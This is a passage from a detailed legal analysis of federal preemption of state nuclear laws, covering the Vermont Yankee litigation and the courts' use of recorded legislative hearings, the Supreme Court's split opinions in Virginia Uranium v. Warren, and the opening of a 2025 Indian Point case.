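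The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit also commented on the riverbank study, in a case that reached it in 2012. Entergy had sued the federal government for failing to collect the plant's spent fuel. *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* quotes the Federal Circuit as saying the study was "directly motivated by safety concerns" and "likely preempted under *Pacific Gas*". The Second Circuit found this consistent with its own view of Act 74. But the Federal Circuit was considering a damages claim, and it said only "likely". Its remark also concerned a single safety requirement, so it adds little to the case against the vote.

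### Which provisions fell

In January 2012 the trial court struck down the last sentence of section 6522(c)(4) of Act 74, which required the legislature's approval for storing fuel produced after 21 March 2012. It held that nothing else in the challenged parts of the Act had both a preempted purpose and a preempted effect.

A month later, Vermont suggested that it could still control storage through the limit in subsection (c)(2). On 13 March, Entergy asked the Vermont Public Service Board to declare that this subsection did not require the legislature's approval, according to the Board's *Order re Entergy VY Motion for Declaratory Ruling* (2012). On 19 March, two days before the plant's certificate expired, the trial court barred the state from using (c)(2) to shut the plant down.

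The Second Circuit upheld both injunctions and declared subsections (c)(2) and (c)(4) preempted on their face. Its wording is broader than the trial court's because it covers all of (c)(4), including the part that spared Entergy a legislative vote on building the storage. The injunction it upheld against (c)(4) covered only the last sentence of that subsection.

The Board's power to approve new storage survived, as did the clean energy fund, which Entergy had stopped challenging by the end of the trial. The clause requiring compliance with memoranda also survived. That clause brought in the safety requirements, while the provisions Vermont lost did not mention safety. Neither court struck down the memorandum's safety terms, although Judge Carney's concurrence called its requirements for cask storage "clearly preempted".

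The legislature has never removed the two subsections from *10 V.S.A. § 6522*, which now refers to the Board by its new name, the Public Utility Commission.

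## How the courts admitted and weighed the legislators' statements

Entergy had to persuade the courts that recordings of committee hearings could prove why a legislature had acted, and that these recordings proved it had acted for a forbidden reason. It sued on 18 April 2011, eleven months before the plant's certificate expired, and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep the state from enforcing the challenged laws until a trial.

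### The July 2011 order and the trial

Judge J. Garvan Murtha of the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont refused that request on 18 July in *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC et al v. Shumlin et al* (2011). Entergy wanted some assurance before it spent about $100 million on an October refuelling at a plant that might have to close the following March. Murtha thought only a final ruling could give the company that assurance, and he had already moved the trial up to September. He declined to predict who would win.

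He did write that Entergy had raised serious questions about preemption. In a footnote, he identified the main difficulty with its evidence, which was that some of the many references to safety in the legislative history might be "problematic", but others might "merely reflect legislators' responsible recognition that Vermont cannot regulate radiological health and safety".

Murtha also left open whether the Acts were being challenged on their face, for the purpose behind them, or only as Vermont had applied them. If Entergy was challenging their application, the Senate's refusal in 2010 to approve continued operation might become relevant, because the court would then be examining what the state had done with Act 160 as well as why it had passed the law. At the June hearing, the state's lawyers took a position that became awkward for Vermont on appeal. They said that Acts 74 and 160 themselves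 amounted to a decision to prohibit operation after March 2012, although the legislature could always take the matter up again.

The trial ran from 12 to 14 September 2011 without a jury, so Murtha decided both the facts and the law. Much of the evidence about purpose consisted of sound recordings. Entergy supplied discs of the committee hearings and Senate floor debates that the state had recorded. Exhibits 2 to 124 concerned Act 74, and exhibits 126 to 163 concerned Act 160. Each side also filed an appendix of written excerpts. In his January 2012 ruling in *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin*, Murtha cited Entergy's excerpts for convenience, with the track and start time of each remark, but noted that "the actual evidence is the audio recording". This was a sensible precaution, because a party that picks its own excerpts can leave out the parts of an exchange that hurt its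 case.

The recordings were incomplete because Vermont's House does not record its floor debates and at least one Senate debate on Act 160 also went unrecorded. Most of what the court could hear therefore came from committee meetings, where members question witnesses and think aloud, often weeks before a bill has its final wording.

### What the trial judge found

Murtha began by noting that Act 160 let the legislature, by doing nothing, refuse the plant permission "for any reason, procedural or substantive, stated or unstated, permissible or impermissible". He would not take the stated aims on trust. A later law review article on renewable energy reports that the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont thought a federal court would be "naïve" simply to accept the value a state claims for its legislation.

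Murtha then turned to the recordings and found "overwhelming evidence in the legislative record" that Act 160 was grounded in concerns about radiological safety and in a desire to let the legislature act on those concerns. Act 160 set no safety standard, so a fear of radiation does not by itself explain why legislators wanted a vote on the plant's future. The desire to act matters as much as the fear because it connects the fear to the vote.

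A press report put the number of safety references in the record at nearly 200. Judge Murtha called them "almost too numerous to count", a phrase the Second Circuit quoted. In his account of the hearings on Act 74, he also called the remaining references "too numerous to recount here" and cited more than thirty pages of excerpts in Entergy's appendix. The figure of 200 is therefore best attributed to the newspaper, not the judge. A total would prove little, because it would depend on whether the count included witnesses' answers, questions about terrorism, and warnings not to mention safety, and because the excerpts came from a party that wanted the number to be high.

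Murtha used a method from two 1977 Supreme Court decisions to determine whether legislators' concern about safety made the law invalid. *Arlington Heights* concerned racial discrimination in zoning, and *Mt. Healthy* concerned a teacher who lost a job after speaking out. Under those decisions, a challenger must show that a forbidden reason helped to motivate the government. The government must then prove that it would have done the same thing without that reason. So once Entergy had shown that legislators acted partly out of fear of radiation, Vermont had to prove that they would have passed the same provisions for the sake of price or supply alone.

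### The appeals court's order of analysis

The Second Circuit heard the appeal in January 2013 and ruled that August. Judge Droney wrote the opinion, and Judge Gardephe, a trial judge sitting with the court for the case, joined it. Judge Carney agreed with the result but wrote separately.

In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin*, Droney first asked whether the court should hear a facial challenge. Such a challenge normally fails if the law has a "plainly legitimate sweep", meaning that the state can lawfully apply it in many cases. Act 160 seems to have had one, since the legislature could have refused the plant permission because its power was too expensive, which *Pacific Gas* allows. But Droney concluded that a law enacted for safety reasons has no legitimate applications, however a later legislature might use it.

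This reasoning is close to circular, because it allows the challenge by assuming that Entergy can prove what the challenge is about. The court's practical reasons are more convincing. The judges were reviewing a law that Murtha had already examined in a full trial. They also might never get another chance to rule, because no court can review a legislature's failure to pass a bill.

Droney then turned to the statute's text. He cited a 1940 Supreme Court opinion for the principle that a statute's own words are the most persuasive evidence of its purpose, and he conceded that the aims Vermont drew from Act 160's words would not necessarily interfere with radiological safety. If the inquiry had stopped there, Vermont would have had a good chance of winning. The court looked beyond the text because a state cannot decide a preemption question by describing its own motives, and because the Act told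 officials to study "public health issues" without defining them.

The court then compared the stated aims with what the Acts would do. It concluded that closing Vermont Yankee would do little for cost or diversity of supply, because the plant was a merchant generator. Droney took up the recordings only after making this comparison.

The opinion leaves it unclear whether the recordings would have mattered if Vermont's economic case had been stronger. In discussing Act 74, Droney found the aims implausible and wrote that the court would "therefore turn to the legislative history", which suggests that a state with a sound economic reason might never have to defend its legislators' statements. In discussing Act 160, however, he wrote that the court "must also look" to that history, which suggests that a judge has to examine it in every case.

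Droney accepted Murtha's review of the recordings rather than going through them one by one. He quoted about a dozen remarks and stressed the "remarkable consistency" with which legislators and regulators spoke of safety and of avoiding preemption. In this passage he made almost no use of the distinction Murtha had drawn in July 2011 between problematic and responsible remarks. He wrote that the speakers "repeatedly demonstrated awareness of the potential for a preemption problem" and had disguised their comments accordingly, which treats their knowledge of the law as a sign that they were evading it.

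### How much safety is too much

Few laws have a single purpose, so the court had to decide how large a part safety could play. The Second Circuit's earlier cases were strict. In a 1984 decision about the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, it had written that a state weighing the need for a plant may "not even consider the safety aspects". Under that test alone, one sincere remark about radiation from an influential senator might be enough to invalidate a law.

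Droney cited that decision but applied a milder rule. In a footnote, he wrote that the court was asking whether safety was the primary purpose of Act 160, "not simply whether safety was only one of several considerations". In support, he cited *Pacific Gas*, where the Supreme Court upheld California's law even though it recognised that nuclear waste raises both safety and economic problems. He also cited a 1994 ruling in which the Second Circuit identified the "primary interest" behind a New York City law on tobacco advertising.

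*Pacific Gas* does not contain the words "primary purpose", and Droney acknowledged that the Supreme Court had not explained very clearly how to weigh mixed motives. Under one sentence in that opinion, a state may not ban construction "for safety reasons". Under another, the test is whether "there is a non-safety rationale", which a state could meet with a single genuine non-safety reason. Vermont would have preferred a test based on the second sentence. Droney replied that a court need not find that safety was the sole purpose, and quoted Justice Scalia's remark, from a 1987 dissent, that to look for a sole purpose is "probably to look for something that does not exist". Scalia made the remark while arguing that courts should not strike down laws for their motives at all.

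The court did not set the threshold. Droney wrote that a record so full of references to radiological safety "meets any conceivable standard". That was enough to decide the case, but it gives little guidance for cases in which legislators discussed safety and money about equally.

### The burden of proof and the level of scrutiny

The Second Circuit rejected the method Murtha had taken from the discrimination and free-speech cases. Droney wrote that a party asserting preemption has to prove it, citing *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), in which a nuclear company had tried to escape punitive damages for an employee's contamination. Entergy therefore carried the burden throughout, and Vermont did not have to show that it would have passed the same laws anyway.

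Together with the primary-purpose rule, this should have made Entergy's task considerably harder, because it now had to prove that safety was the main aim and not just one motive among several. Yet the court did not send the case back for Murtha to weigh the recordings again under the stricter test. It agreed with his analysis "insofar as" he had identified safety as the primary purpose. But the finding it quoted from him was that Act 160 was "grounded in" safety concerns, a phrase from *Pacific Gas* that can describe a law with several grounds. The court also did not explain how much deference it owed him. Appeals judges accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, but decide questions of law afresh. Droney recited both rules without saying whether a legislature's purpose is a question of fact or of law.

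Vermont also seems to have borne some of the burden of proof in practice. Droney wrote that its reasons for closing the plant were "not adequately supported by the record", and near the end of the opinion he counted its failure to offer plausible reasons against the Acts. If the burden was Entergy's, Vermont's weak economic case left it without a good rebuttal but did not prove a safety purpose. That proof had to come from the recordings and, for Act 74, from the safety terms in the 2005 memorandum.

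The parties also disputed how closely the court should examine the legislature's purpose. Vermont asked for something like rational basis review, the lenient test that courts apply to most economic legislation. A law passes that test if it is reasonably connected to a legitimate aim, whether or not legislators actually had that aim in mind. Vermont would very probably have won under this test. The court refused to apply it because it would have prevented the court from finding the "true purpose" of the Acts, and a state could then close a plant out of fear of radiation as long as it gave another reason.

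The refusal follows from the sentence in *Pacific Gas* that forbids a moratorium grounded in safety concerns. It is harder to reconcile with the justices' decision in that case to accept California's stated purpose and not look for another. Droney admitted that *Pacific Gas* had not said how much scrutiny a court should apply. He inferred a "more searching review" from its warning that a state may not judge nuclear power too unsafe to develop further.

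### The precedents for using legislative history

Vermont argued that the justices' warning in *Pacific Gas* about inquiries into motive ruled out using legislative history against a state law. Droney called the warning dictum, a remark that was not needed for the decision and does not bind later courts. He pointed out that the justices had relied on a committee report to learn California's purpose and had closely examined the history of the Atomic Energy Act to learn what Congress meant. He saw no reason to treat a state statute differently.

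Judges read the history of a federal statute to find out what its words mean, and a mistake leads them to misinterpret it. Here the court used legislators' statements to strike down a law whose stated aims it had just called permissible, a difference the opinion does not discuss.

Droney's main direct authority was the passage in *English v. General Electric* that refers to the motivation behind a state law. The justices had qualified that passage in the same opinion, noting that they were not deciding whether the point about legislative purpose was part of the holding of *Pacific Gas*. Droney acknowledged this qualification in a footnote. The employee's claim in *English* also arose under a general rule about emotional distress, which nobody had adopted with nuclear plants in mind, so the justices had no occasion to examine a legislature's motives.

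*Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992) concerned Illinois rules for licensing hazardous waste workers, which overlapped with federal workplace safety rules. The Supreme Court said that it had "refused to rely solely on the legislature's professed purpose" and had also looked at a law's effects. It repeated an older warning that a state could otherwise defeat almost any federal law by publishing a committee report that named some other interest. Droney used *Gade* to justify looking behind Vermont's stated aims. It is good authority for that, although California won *Pacific Gas* more or less because a committee report named another interest.

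*Gade* is weaker support for the next step. Under *Gade*, a harmless purpose does not excuse a law whose effects intrude on an area reserved for federal regulation. Vermont's situation was nearly the reverse, because Entergy objected to the purpose of Act 160. The law's main effect was that a nuclear plant might close, which a state may bring about for economic reasons.

The closest precedent was *Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians v. Nielson* (2004), from the federal appeals court that covers Utah. Utah had passed a series of laws to obstruct a group of utilities' plan to store spent fuel on the Skull Valley reservation. The court consulted the laws' legislative history and struck them down. It said that the Supreme Court's cases required it to consider a state law's purpose "along with its effects". *Skull Valley* therefore supports using hearings and debates in a nuclear case, but as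 one part of an inquiry that includes what the law does.

Droney found some further support in two earlier cases. In 1986 a federal trial court consulted legislative history when it considered a Suffolk County, New York, law about the Shoreham plant. In 2006 the Second Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Sotomayor, who later joined the Supreme Court, said that judges dealing with a town's rules on towing companies must consider the legislative history as well as the text. But the federal statute in the towing case preserved local rules that were genuinely about safety, so the town's reasons were bound to matter.

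Droney acknowledged that other appeals courts had been more doubtful. The Seventh Circuit had written in 1990 that it was "not clear how heavily legislative purpose is to be weighed", and the First Circuit had read *Pacific Gas* in 1989 as calling for an analysis of a law's text and effect. Droney conceded that *Pacific Gas* "does not explain with precision" what part legislative history should play. He concluded only that such history was "an important source" for detecting a forbidden motive, a modest claim given how heavily the decision relied on it. The question was still unsettled when the Supreme Court divided over legislators' motives in 2019.

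### Vermont's objections

Vermont objected that a few speakers could not represent the whole legislature. The General Assembly has 150 representatives and 30 senators, and the opinion quotes only a small number of them, along with officials and witnesses who had no vote. The court accepted that members vote for different reasons, but it held that the remarks were part of a consistent effort by the people who drafted the bill and saw it through, not "isolated comments by a few legislators".

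This answer is reasonable because committee members and the officials who advise them know more about why a bill is worded as it is than a member who first sees it on the floor. But it does not show what the other legislators thought they were voting for. The floor manager had presented Act 160 to the Senate as a bill about energy prices, not safety.

Vermont also objected that much of the history of Act 160 was "missing or incomplete". It described its legislature as a "part-time citizen body" that issues no formal committee reports and has no duty to keep complete records. The legislature records its hearings but does not transcribe them at the time, and the recordings often do not identify the speaker. Nine other states, including Utah, which had lost *Skull Valley*, supported Vermont in a joint brief. The National Conference of State Legislatures also filed a brief supporting Vermont.

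Droney replied that informal record-keeping might make the judges' task harder but did not "immunize Act 160 from judicial inquiry". Otherwise a state could protect any law by keeping no record of how it was made. That is a fair answer to the suggestion that courts should ignore the recordings altogether, but it does not address the possibility that the missing material would have helped Vermont. Since Entergy had the burden of proof, such doubts should have counted against Entergy. The court instead counted an "inadequate and misleading legislative record" among Vermont's failings. "Misleading" fairly describes some of the editing, but calling the record "inadequate" blames the state for the ordinary habits of a small legislature.

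Vermont's remaining argument was that the Acts were only "process statutes", which moved a decision from the Public Service Board to elected legislators without setting safety rules or closing a plant. A state is normally free to arrange its own government. Vermont also relied on the presumption that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, and it could cite Justice Brandeis's view that permission to run a public utility is a special privilege that a state may give or withhold.

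The court agreed that "the mere transfer of authority" to a legislature is not enough for preemption, but held that this transfer was different because of its purpose and because it put the decision beyond judicial review. Droney wrote that the presumption in favour of state power did not help Vermont either, because nuclear safety has never been one of the states' traditional subjects. That depends on how one describes the subject of the Acts. If they were about whether Vermont needed the power, they fell within an authority that states had held for decades, and they counted as nuclear safety laws only because of the court's finding about their purpose.

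Vermont's earlier position made the argument less credible. In June 2011 its lawyers told the trial court that the Acts amounted to a decision to prohibit operation after March 2012, but on appeal they described the same Acts as a change in procedure. Both descriptions are partly accurate, since the Acts ended the plant's permission to operate unless the legislature voted to continue it. But because the plant would close by default, the Acts did more than change who would decide.

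Droney added that Vermonters had other ways to raise their fears about the plant. Under federal law, anyone whose interests may be affected by a licensing decision can ask the NRC for a hearing, and federal appeals courts can review the agency's final orders. Vermont could have argued about safety openly through these routes, but the decision would have stayed with the NRC, whose judgment many of the speakers distrusted.

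### Judge Carney's concurrence

Judge Carney joined the ruling "reluctantly". She wrote in *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* that no reader of the record could fairly claim that the Acts were not grounded in safety concerns, but she objected to the rule that made those concerns decisive. She traced the rule to a single phrase in *Pacific Gas* and found little support for it in the text of the Atomic Energy Act. The parties had cited no case in which the Supreme Court had used that Act to strike down a state statute or damages award. California had won in *Pacific Gas*, and the justices had also rejected the preemption claims in *Silkwood* and *English*.

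Carney would have judged a law by what it does. She had no doubt that Congress meant to forbid states from imposing safety requirements, such as telling a nuclear plant which kind of backup generator to install or how to guard against leaks. But she did not think a state imposes such a requirement when it declines to let a plant continue after its licence period ends. She argued that Congress never required any state to host a reactor, and that the expiry of a licence is a "natural inflection point" at which a state might change its mind. Apart from the memorandum's terms on cask storage, Acts 74 and 160 imposed no safety requirements. She thought it "anomalous" that expressions of concern could invalidate such "largely procedural statutes".

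Carney's approach resembles Justice Blackmun's in *Pacific Gas*, and she quoted his remark that Congress had shown no clear purpose to make states "blind to whatever special dangers are posed by nuclear plants". She also doubted that legislators could avoid thinking about safety when deciding whether to allow nuclear power. But the majority in *Pacific Gas* had declined to adopt Blackmun's view. Under the current precedents, as Heflin summarises them, a safety purpose is enough for preemption, whatever the law's effect on the plant. As an appeals judge, Carney could not overrule the Supreme Court, but she invited the justices to reconsider.

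She also warned that the rule, by giving decisive weight to motive and none to impact, "creates an irresistible incentive for States to do their best to mask their concerns". The majority's findings are good evidence that she was right about the incentive. Seven years before she wrote, Vermont's senators were already looking for "another word for safety", and their advisers were explaining why *Pacific Gas* made one necessary.

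The attempt to hide the subject became some of the best evidence against the state because it was caught on tape. The majority could cite this as a sign that masking backfires. But if the lawyers had given the same advice in private, or if the Senate had kept records as sparse as those of the House floor, the bills might have had the same wording and the court would have known much less about how it was chosen. A legislature that discussed radiation frankly would have given Entergy the evidence it needed without any need to prove concealment. The rule therefore treats candid legislators no better than those who hide their purpose clumsily, and it most favors those who take legal advice early and in private.

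The court's comparison of stated aims with likely effects limits this problem somewhat, because it does not depend on what anybody said. Even without the recordings, Vermont would have had trouble explaining how closing a merchant plant saved its residents money. But the comparison can only show that a stated reason is weak, so the court went back to the recordings to identify the real one. Carney also thought the many remarks about safety overshadowed the legislature's real attempt to deal with economic questions.

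### The outcome

The Second Circuit upheld the permanent injunctions against Act 160 and the storage provisions of Act 74. To get such an order, a company must show that it would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order would not damage the public interest. In July 2011 Murtha had found that a temporary order would not prevent any harm before the trial. But a forced shutdown would end a business, and Entergy could not recover its losses from Vermont, because the Eleventh Amendment generally protects states from suits for damages in federal court. The judges saw little hardship for Vermont, since its utilities could still buy whatever power they liked.

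Vermont kept some control over the plant. Murtha had said that his ruling left the state free to refuse a new certificate of public good on any ground that federal law allowed. With Act 160 gone, that decision returned to the Public Service Board, whose rulings Entergy could appeal.

Entergy lost the part of the case about electricity prices. Murtha had held that Vermont, by seeking a below-market contract, violated the dormant Commerce Clause, which bars states from discriminating against or unduly burdening trade with other states. The Second Circuit lifted his injunction as premature. There was no contract to examine, so the judges could not tell whether the terms would harm buyers elsewhere, and the record did not show Vermont trying to stop utilities in other states from negotiating a good price too. For similar reasons, the court did not decide Entergy's claim that federal regulation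 of wholesale rates barred such a contract.

The commerce and nuclear claims both relied on statements in the same hearings about what Vermont intended to do with its power over the plant. The court agreed with Vermont that evidence of intent could not support an injunction on the commerce claim until the state had acted on that intent, but on the nuclear claim it struck down Act 160 without waiting for the legislature to refuse permission on safety grounds. This is partly because Act 160 was already law, while Vermont only hoped for the contract. The larger reason is that a safety purpose is unlawful in itself under *Pacific Gas*, while the Commerce Clause cases Droney cited depend mostly on how a state's measure affects trade.

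The ruling left Entergy free to seek a new certificate from the Board and run the reactor until 2032, but the company closed the plant in 2014, citing cheap gas and low power prices.

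## Virginia's uranium mining ban: the Supreme Court divides on legislators' motives

Five years after the Vermont ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court heard a case that could have stopped courts from examining legislators' motives in nuclear preemption disputes. In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), a company argued that Virginia had banned uranium mining because it feared the radiation hazards of processing the ore. Virginia won six to three, but the six justices on its side split evenly over how much to say against inquiries into motive, and none of the three opinions had a majority.

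### The mine and the mill

The largest known uranium deposit in the United States lies under Coles Hill, in rural Pittsylvania County. After the deposit was discovered in the late 1970s, Virginia's legislature banned uranium mining for a year, and in 1983 it extended the ban until it had set up a permit programme, which it never did. Virginia Uranium wanted to dig up the ore, mill it (crush it and extract the uranium with chemicals) and store the sandy, radioactive waste, called tailings, nearby.

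Under the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC's authority over uranium begins only after the ore's "removal from its place of deposit in nature". The NRC therefore regulates milling and tailings but not conventional mining on private land. The company agreed that the state could ban mining to protect miners, but argued that it had used this power to keep out the later, more hazardous stages because Virginia disagreed with the NRC about how to make them safe. Mills usually operate within 30 miles of a mine, so a state without uranium mines is unlikely to have a mill.

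No court held a trial on Virginia's purpose. The state moved to dismiss the suit, so the courts had to assume that the complaint's factual allegations were true, including those about legislators' aims. The trial court and the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, held that those aims were irrelevant because the NRC does not regulate mining. The justices therefore had to decide whether purpose mattered at all, but not how a company could prove it, which had been the main difficulty in Vermont.

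### Justice Gorsuch: what a state did, not why

Justice Gorsuch wrote the lead opinion, which Justices Thomas and Kavanaugh joined. He began with the savings clause in section 2021(k), which protects state laws with purposes other than radiation safety. The company read the clause as a ban on any state law whose purpose is radiation safety. Gorsuch replied that this reading would require deleting 13 words from the clause and adding two. In his view, a court may examine a state's purpose only when the state regulates an activity that section 2021 covers, such as building a nuclear plant.

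He then argued more broadly that field preemption usually depends on "what the State did, not why it did it". If federal judges regularly investigated legislators' intentions, he wrote, legislatures would debate less openly and resort to "secrecy and subterfuge". He also doubted that judges could determine those intentions. A legislator may have both a forbidden reason for a vote and a permitted one that would have been enough by itself. Nobody has settled what share of legislators must hold the forbidden reason before a court can attribute it to the whole legislature, and state legislative records are often thinner than those of Congress.

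Despite these objections, Gorsuch did not rule out the inquiry into purpose with which the Vermont decision began. He accepted that a state law on the construction of nuclear plants "risks being subjected to an inquiry into its purposes", and Act 160 concerned the operation of a reactor, which the NRC licenses. He read *Pacific Gas* as a case in which the state had come close to "core federal powers", and declined to extend it to mining.

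Gorsuch did admit to a "wrinkle", which was that California's moratorium had decided whether anyone could build a plant, while the NRC controls how companies build and run one. If that distinction holds, the Court had no reason under the savings clause to ask about California's purpose, and *Pacific Gas* may have "made more of state legislative purposes" than the statute allows. The same reasoning could apply to Act 160, which decided whether a plant would keep running. A state in Vermont's position could cite this passage to ask the Court to reconsider *Pacific Gas*. It could also cite Gorsuch's suggestion that judges looking for a purpose might consider only the statute's text, since Act 160's stated aims were economic and environmental.

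### Justice Ginsburg: the same result on narrower grounds

Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, agreed that Virginia could ban mining "whatever the reason for the law's enactment", because Congress had left private mining to the states. But she refused to join Gorsuch's discussion of motive, which she wrote "sweeps well beyond the confines of this case". Gorsuch answered in a footnote that he and the two justices who joined his opinion considered the discussion "essential".

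Ginsburg was not surprised that the Court in *Pacific Gas* had asked why California passed its moratorium, since the federal government closely regulates reactor construction for safety. She wrote that, to the extent that the Atomic Energy Act preempts state laws for their purpose, it preempts only rules for activities that need a federal licence, when those rules are motivated by fear of radiation from those activities. The Second Circuit's description of Act 160 closely matches this category.

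She still did not endorse what the Second Circuit did. She pointed out that the Court had upheld state law in *Pacific Gas*, *Silkwood* and *English*, and had not found preemption based on a state's purpose in any of them. She also did not say whether a judge may find that purpose in committee hearings or only in a statute's words and effects.

### Chief Justice Roberts: a ban as a pretext

Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Breyer and Alito, complained that Gorsuch had rebutted an argument nobody had made. Everyone agreed that Virginia could regulate the safety of mining. Roberts asked whether the state could use that power with "the purpose and effect" of regulating milling and tailings, and he thought *Pacific Gas* had already answered that question. In that case, California had also used a power that belonged to the states, and the Court had still found it necessary to ask why.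 California had given an economic reason, but Virginia had not yet offered any reason other than safety.

Roberts cited *Entergy v. Shumlin* as a case in which a court had recognised a pretext. He also relied on *Skull Valley*, in which Utah had tried to stop a spent-fuel facility by restricting police, fire and rubbish services and removing its investors' limited liability. He warned that if courts ignored purpose, a state could defeat federal nuclear policy unless it was "boneheaded enough to express its real purpose in the statute". Act 160 would fail under his approach if the evidence supported the Second Circuit's finding.

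He also pointed out a weakness in the other two opinions. States have as much authority over whether to build a reactor as over whether to mine uranium, so it is hard to see why a state's purpose should matter for one and not the other. Gorsuch comes close to conceding this with his "wrinkle." The best reply is that a reactor needs an NRC licence, while the NRC has never had a role in private mining.

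### Mixed motives and the testimony of legislators

The practical problems came up at oral argument in November 2018. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript, *Virginia Uranium, Inc., et al. v. John Warren, et al* (2018), Justice Kavanaugh asked how a court should treat a law with two purposes. Roberts imagined a legislature of 60 members that passes a law to protect miners, while 20 of them call it "a great way to keep nuclear energy out of the state". Charles Cooper, the company's lawyer, replied that courts cannot simply accept a statute's stated purpose, and cited the Vermont case. His reply explains why a court should look beyond the stated purpose, but not whether statements by 20 of 60 members are enough to establish a different one.

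Cooper proposed the *Arlington Heights* test, which the Second Circuit had rejected because it shifts the burden of proof to the state. Noel Francisco, the U.S. Solicitor General, argued on the company's side but wanted the challenger to prove that the forbidden purpose was the "principal or predominant" one. He also said courts should uphold a law if there was a plausible reason for it other than safety, unless the law's text, legislative history or historical context ruled that reason out. Cooper objected that this was too lenient, while Virginia's lawyer was willing to accept it as a fallback.

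Francisco's burden of proof is close to the Second Circuit's primary-purpose rule, but his plausibility test is easier for states to pass. Vermont would probably have failed it anyway, because the Second Circuit found the state's economic reasons implausible for a merchant generator. In a brief supporting the mining company, Entergy (2018) wrote that the Vermont trial judge had found safety to be "a primary motivating force" behind Act 160. The word "a" allows for another force of equal weight, which is the problem Kavanaugh had raised.

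Justice Sotomayor asked, "Is this going to require deposing every single legislative member?" Cooper said he knew of no case where anyone had done that, since courts rely on the text, the legislative history and the circumstances in which a law was passed. The Vermont litigation partly supports him, because Entergy relied mainly on recordings that the state had made. The Preemption Law Professors (2018), five academics who filed a brief for Virginia, argued that responsibly establishing a legislature's collective motive would require testimony from many of its members, the governor and perhaps lobbyists. They pointed out that the federal constitution and many state constitutions, including Virginia's, protect legislators from being questioned in court about their speeches and votes.

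Ten states raised a related problem in their *Brief of Indiana, Washington, Hawaii, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey, Oregon, Pennsylvania*. Indiana does not publish its legislative debates, so a company challenging an old Indiana law might have only the memories of retired lawmakers to rely on. The states called this absurd and asked the Court to treat purpose as a question of law, which judges would answer mainly from the statute. A court could also hold that a challenger without records has failed to prove its case, but then the states that keep the fewest records would be the safest from challenge.

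To show legislators' motives, the mining company cited remarks by people who were not enacting the ban when they spoke. As Indiana, Washington and other states noted, the remarks came from members of a study group in 1984 and, in 2013, from legislators who had voted to keep the ban. Entergy's use of the 2010 Senate debate had the same weakness.

### Identical laws with different histories

Justice Kagan asked Cooper whether two states could pass identical statutes and get different results because their legislative histories differed. He conceded that they could. The Preemption Law Professors argued that, under the company's theory, federal law would preempt a subsidy for wind or coal power if legislators had partly hoped it would reduce the use of nuclear power and its dangers. The same subsidy would survive in a state where nobody had mentioned the subject.

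It can also happen within one state. A legislature that loses in court could pass the same words again after what a 1968 Supreme Court opinion, which both briefs quoted, called a "wiser" speech. Residents and companies would then live under the rule the court had struck down, with only the legislative record changed.

Kagan saw "real opportunities for gamesmanship", much as Judge Carney had in the Vermont case. Cooper answered that Vermont's legislators had tried to hide their purpose, but the courts found it anyway. That example cannot show how many legislatures have hidden their purpose successfully.

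The objection is weaker in nuclear law than it first appears, because Congress wrote the word "purposes" into section 2021(k). A rule that depends on purpose will sometimes treat identical laws differently. Gorsuch seemed to accept this at oral argument, when he said the Court was "stuck with purpose whether we like it or not". In his later opinion, he limited the activities the rule covers but did not deny that the statute contains the word.

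The objection is much stronger outside nuclear law. Cooper told the justices that his side had found no other federal statute under which preemption depends on a state's purpose. The law professors listed immigration, arbitration, foreign affairs, railroads and energy rates as fields in which the Court looks at what a state law does. In a 2010 class-action case, the Court had said that one reason to avoid inquiring into a state's purpose is that courts would treat identical state laws differently.

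### Counting the votes

Six justices agreed that purpose is irrelevant when a state regulates mining on private land, and three disagreed. Only three signed Gorsuch's general case against investigating motives, fewer than the oral argument had suggested. The day after the argument, Emily Hammond wrote in SCOTUSblog's *Justices express skepticism over using legislative motive in pre-emption analysis* that a majority seemed unwilling to open "that Pandora's box".

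The count is quite different for laws about reactors, such as Act 160, because no justice voted to stop courts from asking why a state had passed one. Roberts and the two justices with him thought *Pacific Gas* required an inquiry into purpose, and Ginsburg's group thought the inquiry in that case had been proper. Gorsuch's group doubted that the statute had authorised the inquiry but did not propose to overrule the decision.

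When no opinion has a majority, lower courts generally follow the narrowest ground that supports the result. Here that is roughly Ginsburg's position that the Atomic Energy Act does not preempt a state's ban on an activity Congress left to the states, whatever the state's reason. That rule doesn't cover Act 160, because Congress gave the NRC authority over operating reactors, or Act 74, because the NRC also regulates spent fuel storage.

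Virginia had made the same distinction. When Sotomayor asked how its ban differed from the Vermont laws, Toby Heytens, the state's solicitor general, said Vermont had acted directly on a plant the NRC regulated. The ten states supporting Virginia read the Vermont decision the same way. The winning side therefore did not need to ask the Court to overrule that decision.

*Entergy v. Shumlin* therefore remains binding on federal trial courts in Vermont, New York and Connecticut, the three states in the Second Circuit, and on later panels of that court. Judges elsewhere can choose whether to follow it. Roberts's dissent cites the case, which gives it some added prestige but doesn't make it binding on more courts. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether recorded hearings can prove a state's purpose.

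Hammond concluded in SCOTUSblog's *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted* that the role of legislative purpose was still unsettled, and expected more disputes as the Court's membership changed. Ginsburg and Breyer, who were on opposite sides in 2019, have since left the Court. In 2025 a federal trial court in New York, where the Vermont decision is binding, ruled on a state ban on a closed nuclear plant's discharges into the Hudson River.

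## New York's Hudson River discharge ban: purpose and effect in a 2025 ruling

The last reactor at Indian Point, a nuclear plant about 45 miles north of Midtown Manhattan, shut down in 2021. Holtec International, which is dismantling the plant, has to dispose of water containing tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen that had leaked at Vermont Yankee. Nobody has a practical way to remove the tritium. The plant had released millions of gallons of such water into the Hudson River while it operated, and Holtec planned to release more until New York's legislature prohibited it in 2023.

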